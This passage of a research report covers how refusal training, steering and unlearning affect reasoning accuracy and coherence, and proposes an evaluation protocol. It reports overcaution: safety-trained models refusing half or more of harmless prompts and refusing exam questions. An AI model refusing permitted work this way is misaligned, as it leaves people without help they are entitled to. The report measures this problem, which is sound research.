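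Huang and colleagues repeated the GPQA test with two other reasoning models built on Qwen-32B-instruct. DirectRefusal lowered the accuracy of both by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and by 8 points for LIMO-32B. LIMO-32B's share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent, so SafeChain made it less accurate and no safer.

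The experiment is close to a worst case because the models were trained on 1,000 harmful requests and no mathematics or science that might have kept their other skills in use. It also tested only one order of training, so it can't show whether the order caused the weaker reasoning. Huang and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Their safety test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score.

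### Does unfamiliar training data cause the loss?

A DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain replies, and the DeepSeek model in the experiment lost the least from training on them. Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. In their method, DGR, the model rewrites the reasoning and refusals in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite is too long or includes comments about the rewriting task, DGR keeps the original.

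They used s1.1-7B, whose average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks was 57.8 percent before refusal training.

| Safety data | Accuracy after training on the original | Accuracy after training on the rewrite | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% |

On three tests with harmful requests, 96 to 98 percent of replies were safe after training on the rewrites, compared with 98 to 99.5 percent after training on the originals. Rewriting recovered much of the accuracy with only a small loss of safety, except with STAR-1, where it recovered little accuracy.

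Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as the model moves away from its original way of writing. They measured this distance by comparing the trained and original models' answers to MATH500 questions. This is partly circular, because a model that starts to get mathematics wrong or refuse it will write answers unlike the original ones, whatever the cause. The figures are also noisy. Training on 600 unrewritten examples seems to have given an accuracy of 16.4 percent in one experiment and 29.0 percent in another.

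The rewriting results are better evidence, since the requests and the decisions to refuse stayed the same. But rewriting DirectRefusal replaces one fixed sentence with many different ones, and that variety may have helped. Having a different model do the rewriting would separate the two explanations.

Unfamiliar data doesn't have to cause a large loss. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three models on DirectRefusal as it stood but restricted how the weights could change. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weight matrix W stays fixed and training adjusts only two thin matrices, B and A:

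W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the rank (the number of columns in B) and α is a scaling constant, unrelated to steering strength. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, whereas LoRA with a rank of 1 trains 8,000. LoRA with a rank of 1 made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the original. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on both the data and how freely training can alter the weights. Other safety training has also done little harm to reasoning. With *AdvChain* (2025), a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 and lost 2.0 on AIME.

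A model can keep its accuracy and still refuse harmless requests. Before refusal training, s1.1-7B answered all of XSTest's safe prompts. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half of them. After training on R1-ACT, which includes 100 harmless requests with helpful answers, it refused 19 percent. Training on just ten of R1-ACT's harmful examples led it to refuse 56 percent. Xie and colleagues don't report separate over-refusal rates for the rewritten data, so it isn't known whether DGR reduces over-refusal.

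### Capability training that preserves safety

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon dispute that safety and capability have to conflict. They first train models for mathematics and programming, then check whether the models have become less safe. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

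Their theory treats a reply as following one of several reasoning paths r. Let p(r) be the original probability of a path, g(r) its chance of reaching a correct answer, and β the strength of the penalty. The ideal outcome of training is

p*(r) ∝ p(r) w(r), with w(r) = exp[g(r)/β]

Training thus makes successful paths more common. If s(r) is the chance that a path is safe, then

change in average safety = Cov(s, w) / average of w

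with both the covariance and the average taken over the original model's paths. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

This holds for each prompt separately. In a real network, all prompts share the same weights, so training on one kind of prompt can change the replies to another. A safety tax consists of this spillover, which the theory leaves out.

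In the experiments, the share of harmful replies fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, but was about 25 points higher in models that had learned reasoning by ordinary fine-tuning. An exception to the decline after reinforcement learning was the 32-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues trained themselves. Its harmful replies on the largest of their five safety tests rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent, far more than chance would explain.

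That model had also gained very little. Its accuracy rose from 81.6 to 82.2 percent on MATH500, and on AIME it solved one more problem out of 30. The two fine-tuned models scored above 90 percent on MATH500 and above 50 percent on AIME. Safety is easier to preserve when training changes little, much as weak steering leaves exam scores alone. (One table appears to show a different model losing 25 points on GSM8K, but it probably lists that model under the wrong starting point. Compared with the starting model named elsewhere in the paper, it gained 0.6.)

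The study is good evidence that capability training needn't make a model much less safe. It doesn't show that refusal training would leave reasoning intact. It also gives no over-refusal rates, because its safety tests contain only unsafe prompts.

### Safety reasoning that ends in more refusals

Ideally, a reasoning model would use its reasoning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested three ways of inserting safety reminders into the reasoning and six kinds of safety training, each on four models. Four classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal, and the rates below are average shares of the votes.

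| Model | Safety training | Complied with harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None added | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None added | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ThinkSafe | 18.8% | 52.3% |

Over-refusal rose in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and model, and no combination lowered both rates. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Ri and colleagues write that the interventions substantially reduce helpfulness on harmless prompts, which is a fair summary with a few exceptions. For instance, STAR-1 made GPT-OSS-20B refuse far fewer harmless prompts, but the model then complied with most of the harmful ones.

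Longer reasoning may not fix over-refusal, because whether a model refuses is mostly determined early in its reasoning. A simple classifier used the hidden state at the first reasoning token to predict whether the model would refuse. Its balanced accuracy was 76 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. The study didn't test mathematics or science, so it measures over-refusal and not the safety tax.

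### Dividing a loss of accuracy

A fall in accuracy from 80 to 50 percent could mean that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems, but it could also mean that the model refuses some, answers others without showing its working, or gives answers that the scoring program can't find. Huang et al. and Xie et al. report only the total loss. An evaluator who has the model's replies from before and after refusal training can measure how much of the loss comes from each cause.

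Suppose there are 500 questions. The unchanged model gets 400 right and the changed model 250. The changed model loses 170 of the original 400 and gains 20 others. The evaluator goes down this list for each lost question and stops at the first description that fits, so that no question counts twice:

| Changed model's reply | Questions | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30 | 6 |
| No readable final answer | 50 | 10 |
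| Wrong answer, with reasoning less than a quarter as long as before | 60 | 12 |
| Wrong answer, with reasoning of ordinary length | 30 | 6 |
| **All lost questions** | **170** | **34** |
| Newly correct answers | −20 | −4 |
| **Net loss** | **150** | **30** |

Only the last group of wrong answers, which accounts for 6 points of the loss, clearly suggests that the model reasons worse when it attempts a problem. The other losses still matter to users, but they need different fixes.

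Refusing exam questions is a form of over-refusal. The evaluator has to check for refusals before checking the answer format, since many scoring programs would count a refusal as a formatting error. *JudgeSense* (2026) warns about this problem with judge models, one of which refused a quarter of the items in a relevance test. Dropping the refused questions can inflate a model's score, because the model may refuse the harder or more sensitive ones.

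Unreadable answers include empty replies, loops and reasoning that hits the length limit. Some safety data effectively trains models to produce them. In R1-ACT, 859 of the 959 examples end with an empty answer, and a model that also left its answers empty in mathematics would score zero however well it reasoned. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, discourage unreadable answers by giving them no reward, even when the request is harmful.

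The test itself can also cause a low score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2 percent on MATH500 in Xie and colleagues' tests and 77.2 percent in Cho and colleagues'. Differences in prompts, length limits and how the program finds answers presumably explain most of that gap, which is larger than many of the losses researchers attribute to refusal training. Rerunning the unreadable replies with a longer limit and reading a sample by hand would show how many contain a correct solution.

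Training on DirectRefusal probably shortens a model's reasoning, because each example contains one sentence of reasoning. Training without refusals may have the same effect. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a DeepSeek reasoning model on ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, at most 50 of the model's 676 test replies contained a complete block of reasoning. Part of the safety tax may therefore come from training on examples with hardly any reasoning, whatever their subject. Short reasoning can't explain all of the tax, because the DGR rewrite of DirectRefusal that Xie and colleagues print is just as short.

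A short reasoning trace can accompany a wrong answer without causing it. To check, the evaluator can start the reply with the opening lines of the unchanged model's reasoning and let the changed model continue. If 45 of the 60 answers in the example are then correct, 9 of the 12 points were lost because the model no longer starts to reason, though it still can. The opening lines should contain no part of the solution, or they will give the answer away.

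### Coherence of the reasoning itself

Coherence measures could help distinguish kinds of failure that accuracy scores don't separate among the 30 wrong answers with reasoning of ordinary length. A judge that reads the reasoning might find that in some answers the model drifted off topic or broke into a safety warning halfway through an equation, while in others it argued clearly but made one arithmetic mistake. The judge would have to allow for false starts that the model later corrects, which ordinary schemes for discourse relations handle poorly. Coherence measures would not help with the shortened traces, because a single sentence such as "I should not answer this question!" is coherent.

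Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues scored the coherence of their models' reasoning. Ri and colleagues come closest, but they used safety-related requests rather than exam problems. Three language models labelled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever the reasoning switched between refusal and compliance, the researchers cut it off before and after the switch, generated 100 final answers from each point and compared how many were refusals. If, for example, 98 of the 100 answers are refusals before the switch and 97 after it, the switch had no real effect on the final answer.

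Between 15 and 34 percent of the traces contained at least one swing. Depending on the model, 71 to 92 percent of the swings had no significant effect on the final decision, and about three quarters occurred when the outcome was already almost certain. A coherence judge might give such a trace a lower score for contradicting itself, even though the contradiction made no difference to the answer.

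Steadier reasoning can also be less helpful. One of the interventions, SafePath, adds a short safety reminder at the start of the reasoning. In Phi-4-Reasoning, it reduced the average number of swings per trace from 0.66 to 0.12, so a coherence judge would probably score the traces higher. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 38.5 to 71.9 percent.

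## Turning several scores into one comparison

A loss of capability is hard to interpret without a measure of the intervention's intended effect, because an intervention that changes nothing won't reduce capability either. The intended effect is how much steering strengthened the target trait, how much the model forgot after unlearning, or how many more harmful requests it declined after refusal training.

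Dividing the damage by the intended effect gives a single score that favours weak interventions. Suppose an unsteered model has a trait score of 0 and a coherence of 96, and three steering strengths give it trait and coherence scores of (20, 95), (50, 88) and (80, 82). The coherence lost per point of trait is 0.05, 0.16 and 0.175. The weakest setting has the lowest ratio, but it is no use to someone who needs a trait score of 80.

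### Equal effect or equal cost

It is fairer to tune every method to the same effect and compare the losses in fluency, coherence or reasoning, or to tune them to the same loss and compare the effects. Heyman and Vandeputte take the second approach. They search for steering strengths that bring coherence close to a target level, then interpolate between the nearest settings above and below it. Here are some of their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three traits.

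| Method | Trait at coherence 80 | Trait at the prompted model's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, same strength at every token | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| One layer, strength varies by token, trained on prompted answers | 96.8 | 45.0 |
| One layer, strength varies by token, trained on prompted hidden states | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| All layers, strength varies by token, trained on prompted hidden states | 99.2 | 96.4 |
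| Prompting | – | 95.7 |

The ranking depends on the coherence level at which the methods are compared. At equal coherence, the method in the third row is 21 points behind prompting. Its 98.8 is higher than prompting's 95.7, but the prompted answers scored above 80 for coherence, so those two figures don't compare the methods at equal coherence. The methods in the first two rows also swap ranks when the level changes.

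Testing each method at only one setting often doesn't show which is better. In the experiments of Herbster and colleagues, the mirror method closed 55 percent of the gap in honesty between the maliciously and the honestly instructed model and lowered the MMLU score by 3 points, while the target method closed 77 percent and lowered it by 16. An evaluator would need to know how far the score falls when the mirror method closes 77 percent of the gap, if it can close that much.

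A trait score can also fall again when steering becomes too strong, as *What Can We Actually Steer?* reports. Two steering strengths may then give the same trait score, and the comparison should use the one with the higher coherence, which is normally the weaker one.

### The trade-off score

Izawa and colleagues summarize the whole curve in one number, the average trait score attainable over a range of acceptable coherence. For each coherence level c, let t(c) be the highest trait score among the settings whose coherence is at least c. Then

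score = [1/(ceiling − floor)] × ∫ t(c) dc, from the floor to the ceiling

The floor is the lowest acceptable coherence, which they set at 80. To find the ceiling, they take each method's best coherence and use the lowest of these values. With a floor of 80 and a ceiling of 95, the three settings from the example above give:

| Coherence required | Best trait score available | Width of range | Width × trait |
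|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 82 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| 82 to 88 | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| 88 to 95 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| **80 to 95** | | **15** | **600** |

With the floor at 80, the score is 600/15, or 40. It would be 50 with a floor of 75 and 29 with a floor of 85. The choice of floor can change which method wins. A rival method with a single setting at (35, 95) scores 35 at all three floors, so it loses at 80 and wins at 85. No strong evidence supports any particular floor, so it makes sense to report the score at several.

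The ceiling also causes a problem because it depends on which methods are compared. Suppose the floor is 85 and someone adds a third method whose best coherence is only 90. The ceiling drops to 90, and the first method's score rises from 29 to 38. The first method now beats its rival, which scores 35, although neither method has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by using the unsteered model's coherence as the ceiling and counting the unsteered model as one of each method's settings.

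Testing more settings can raise a method's score but never lower it. In the example, adding a setting at (65, 85) would raise the score from 40 to 43. A fair comparison therefore needs a similar number of settings for each method, spread over the whole range. Izawa and colleagues' method of steering three attention heads got the highest score in 20 of 24 comparisons, but they tested it at 13 strengths and the main competing methods at 11. The two extra strengths probably made little difference, because they were at the top of the range, where coherence is usually lowest.

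The same calculation works for unlearning, with forgetting in place of the trait and performance on retained material in place of coherence.

### Means or a profile

A mean combines the scores at one setting. This table adds a fourth, badly damaged setting to the example.

| Trait, coherence | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 95 | 57.5 | 43.6 | 33.0 |
| 50, 88 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 63.8 |
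| 80, 82 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 95, 50 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 65.5 |

The damaged setting scores higher than (50, 88) on all three means because its strong trait makes up for its poor coherence. It gets no credit under the trade-off score because its coherence is below the floor.

The harmonic mean penalizes a low score most heavily, which is why TOFU uses it for model utility. It suits cases where an answer is useless unless it does well on every measure. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of two scores, is less strict but less sensitive to arbitrary scales. Take two methods with trait and coherence scores of (40, 90) and (60, 58). The harmonic mean ranks the second higher, by 59.0 to 55.4. If a stricter judge halves every coherence score, the harmonic mean ranks the first higher, by 42.4 to 39.1. The geometric mean ranks the first higher both times, because halving one score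 multiplies every method's result by the same factor. Its ranking can still change if a judge subtracts ten points from every score.

The alternative is a profile, which reports every score separately and so can show changes that an overall score hides. In a preliminary run reported in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), fine-tuning clearly shifted two of seven aspects of a model's behaviour, but the overall score didn't move. An average can also hide differences in capability loss. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had a judge rate answers from 1 to 7 before and after storing a model's weights in 3 bits each. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.70 points on average, but losses ranged from 0.09 on simple arithmetic to 1.11 on hard problems. The arithmetic figure is uninformative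 because the unchanged model's arithmetic answers all had the top rating.

A profile, however, doesn't rank methods unless one is better on every score, and it lets people emphasize whichever score suits them. It also produces more false alarms. With eleven independent measures and a 5 percent threshold on each, a harmless intervention has a 43 percent chance of showing at least one "significant" loss. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons to correct for this.

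Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to get a single p-value from accuracy on several test sets. Pooling all the questions works best when the damage is spread across tasks. Testing only the largest standardized drop, with a correction for having selected it, works best when the damage is concentrated in one task. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, falls between the two.

A profile of separate scores records an intervention's effects better than a single score does, but a single score is more useful for choosing among many settings. Evaluators can publish the profile and choose the setting with a combined score whose formula they fixed in advance.

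### Noise, repeated prompts and the worst answers

An unchanged model's score can vary between runs. When Kaplan ran Qwen2.5-7B twice on the same 27 mathematics problems, it solved 19 and then 15. An evaluator who had changed the model between the two runs might have attributed the drop to the change. Even when Kübler and colleagues always took the most probable token, rerunning a model or moving it to different hardware flipped 1.3 to 2.8 percent of its answers between right and wrong.

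Kaplan therefore samples the unchanged model twice on every prompt and compares the changed model with the average of the two. As a check, the difference between the two unchanged samples should average zero regardless of the judge's biases. For Qwen it was −0.05 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.18 to 0.08.

Lowering the temperature to reduce this noise can increase the variance between questions, which repeated sampling cannot reduce. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

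Paired tests assume that the pairs are independent, but pairs that use the same prompt are not. Izawa and colleagues' 200 answers per trait come from 20 questions, each combined with ten system prompts. If the score differences within a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 200 answers carry as much information as about 36 independent ones (200/(1 + 9 × 0.5)). DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error in Miller's data.

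Resampling whole questions deals with this. The evaluator draws 20 questions at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers to each question drawn, and recalculates the cost. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval. Kaplan's study of disposition drift uses this method because it asks each question in six wordings. The library *evalci* (2026) supports paired comparisons grouped by question.

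An average drop in score also doesn't show how the damage is distributed. If five answers in 100 fall from 90 to 0, the average falls by 4.5 points, just as it would if every answer lost 4.5 points. Users would notice the five failures far more. Evaluators should therefore report the share of answers that score below a fixed threshold and the share that loop or never end.

Kaplan reports the number of off-topic answers separately. With 4-bit weights, Qwen's average rating stayed the same, but 4 of its 220 answers went off topic, compared with none in either sample from the unchanged model. If such failures were equally likely in all three samples, all four would fall in the 4-bit sample only about one time in 81. But a further sample, from a speed-up that in theory leaves the output unchanged, had two off-topic answers, so this is only a hint of a real effect. Measuring rare failures requires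 many texts, because even if none of n answers fails, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1.4 percent for 220 answers.

### A margin for "no meaningful loss"

Papers often report that an intervention caused no significant loss, but a small enough test will find no significant loss in anything. To show that a loss is negligible, an evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and then show that the true loss is smaller. The usual method, two one-sided tests, declares two models equivalent if the 90 percent confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within the margin. If only losses matter, the upper end of the interval for the cost is enough. With a margin of 2 points of accuracy:

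| Estimated cost | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.6 to 1.6 | No meaningful loss |
| 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Real loss, but smaller than the margin |
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Undetermined |
| 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 | Meaningful loss |

An example of the second verdict comes from Kaplan, who tested a way of speeding up Llama 3.1 8B that in theory leaves its output unchanged. The ratings fell by 0.14 points, which was statistically significant but well within the margin of 0.3.

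An undetermined result is easy to misreport. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether unlearned models are equivalent to the originals on retained material, within a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure passed, and the paper concludes that equivalence is "rejected". One measure of plot similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.79, which is probably a meaningful change. Another fell only from 1.0 to 0.979, and small samples are a likely reason it did not pass, so "undetermined" would be a fairer description of that result.

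The margin should come from what users would notice or care about. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, sets it at the level of variation between training runs. Used alone, that rule would give noisier experiments a wider margin, though the paper adds that differences this small wouldn't matter to an attacker. The margin should also be set before the results are known. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points, or 8 questions out of 160, and its plan was final before six of its eight training runs began.

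### How many questions a test needs

For a paired test of accuracy, the number of questions depends on the drop δ to be detected and on the share p of answers that flip in either direction. Each question contributes a difference of 1, 0 or −1, with a variance of p − δ². Putting this into Miller's formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p − δ²)/δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop, known as 80 percent power. For a 2-point drop at Kübler and colleagues' typical flip rate of 10 percent,

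n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004 ≈ 1,950

| Answers that flip | 1-point drop | 2-point drop | 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,920 | 970 |

A one-sided test for losses uses 1.645 instead of 1.96 and needs about 1,540 questions instead of 1,950. Showing that a loss is below a 2-point margin also takes about 1,540 questions if the true loss is zero. If the true loss is 1 point, it takes about 6,200, because the true loss is then only 1 point below the margin.

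Many test sets in research on steering and refusal training are far too small to detect small drops reliably. On a set of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, an evaluator can reliably detect only drops of about 6 points or more if the flip rate is 10 percent.

An evaluator can save work by leaving out questions that never flip. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping such questions almost halved the test while keeping 86 to 89 percent of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Leaving them out is riskier when testing strong steering or unlearning, which may break previously stable answers.

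For judge scores, precision depends on the spread of the paired differences rather than the flip rate. In Kaplan's experiment the spread was 0.84 points, so 220 prompts gave an interval of ±0.11, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would have taken about 1,100. Only 8 percent of the variance came from variation in the judge's own ratings, so adding prompts would improve precision much more than using a more consistent judge.

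### A protocol for one intervention

This report proposes the following protocol, which combines methods that researchers have used separately. Nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

1. **Write down the plan.** Before generating any text, state the intended effect, the lowest acceptable coherence, the threshold for a failed answer and a margin for each measure. Two points of accuracy is a reasonable starting margin for a general-purpose model.

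2. **Run the baselines.** Sample the unchanged model twice. Then give it a plain prompt that asks for the target behaviour: adopt the persona, don't discuss the forgotten subject, or decline harmful requests. If prompting achieves the same effect at a lower cost, the intervention needs some other justification, such as resistance to users who try to override a prompt. For steering, also run the steering software with the strength set to zero.

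3. **Test several strengths.** Use at least five steering strengths or training checkpoints, from barely effective to clearly damaging. Choose the final setting on one set of prompts and measure its cost on another, so that lucky results don't carry over.

4. **Match each question to a measure.**

| Question | Measure | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Did the intervention work? | Trait score, forgetting, or compliance with harmful requests | Target prompts |
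| Does the model still predict ordinary text? | Ratio of held-out perplexities | Human text unrelated to the target |
| Does it get stuck? | Share of answers that loop or hit the length limit | All open-ended prompts |
| Does it still write well? | Separate judge scores for fluency and coherence | At least 220 different open-ended prompts |
| Does it still reason? | Accuracy of written solutions, with refusals and missing answers counted separately | About 2,000 problems |
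| Does it refuse too much? | Over-refusal rate | Harmless prompts with alarming words |
| Is there damage close to the target? | Accuracy and judge scores | Related topics; for unlearning, also fluency on the forget set |

If users can switch the model's reasoning on or off, evaluators should test both modes. In Kaplan's drift study, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical advice, up to three quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

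5. **Check the judge on known cases.** It should find no difference between the two unchanged samples and a clear loss in text from a setting that is obviously too strong. Where answers have a known solution, compare its ratings with correctness. Kaplan's judge gave hard problems an average of 6.07 when the answer was right and 2.45 when it was wrong. Have a judge from another model family rate a tenth of the texts.

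6. **Have people rate about 300 texts.** Three people who had no part in the study should rate each one without knowing which model wrote it. Take 200 of the texts from 100 random prompts answered by both models, which gives a human estimate of the cost. Choose the other 100 from the middle and bottom of the judge's range, where agreement is least certain. If the correlation between judge and human ratings is 0.6 on the 200 random texts, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.50 to 0.68. With 50 texts it would run from 0.39 to 0.75. Kaplan's own check of 32 ratings found none to dispute, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9 percent.

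7. **Report the curve and the profile.** Plot effect against cost for every strength, with prompting as a separate point. At the chosen setting, give each measure's paired difference, its interval resampled by prompt, the share of failed answers and one of the four verdicts on its margin. If a single number is necessary, give the trade-off score at three floors.

8. **Validate a cheap measure before relying on it.** Perplexity or the type-token ratio could save a great deal of judging, but such substitutes can fail badly. In Kaplan's pilot, measures based on length and on agreement with the original model's tokens accepted 37 percent of the answers that the judge found unacceptable. Coherence is also a poor substitute for accuracy on single answers, since Sprejer and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.30.

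Evaluators should first test the measure on made-up loops, shuffled sentences, contradictions and short refusals to learn which faults it misses. The next step is to correlate it with the human ratings within each steering strength or checkpoint, because pooling them lets a few collapsed settings produce a high correlation. The last step is to set a threshold and apply it to at least 60 new texts that people have rated as bad, preferably from a different intervention. If the measure catches all 60, it probably misses fewer than 5 percent of texts like them. Evaluators should also check how many good texts it rejects. They can use a measure that passes to narrow down the settings, but should still use the full set of measures to choose the final one.
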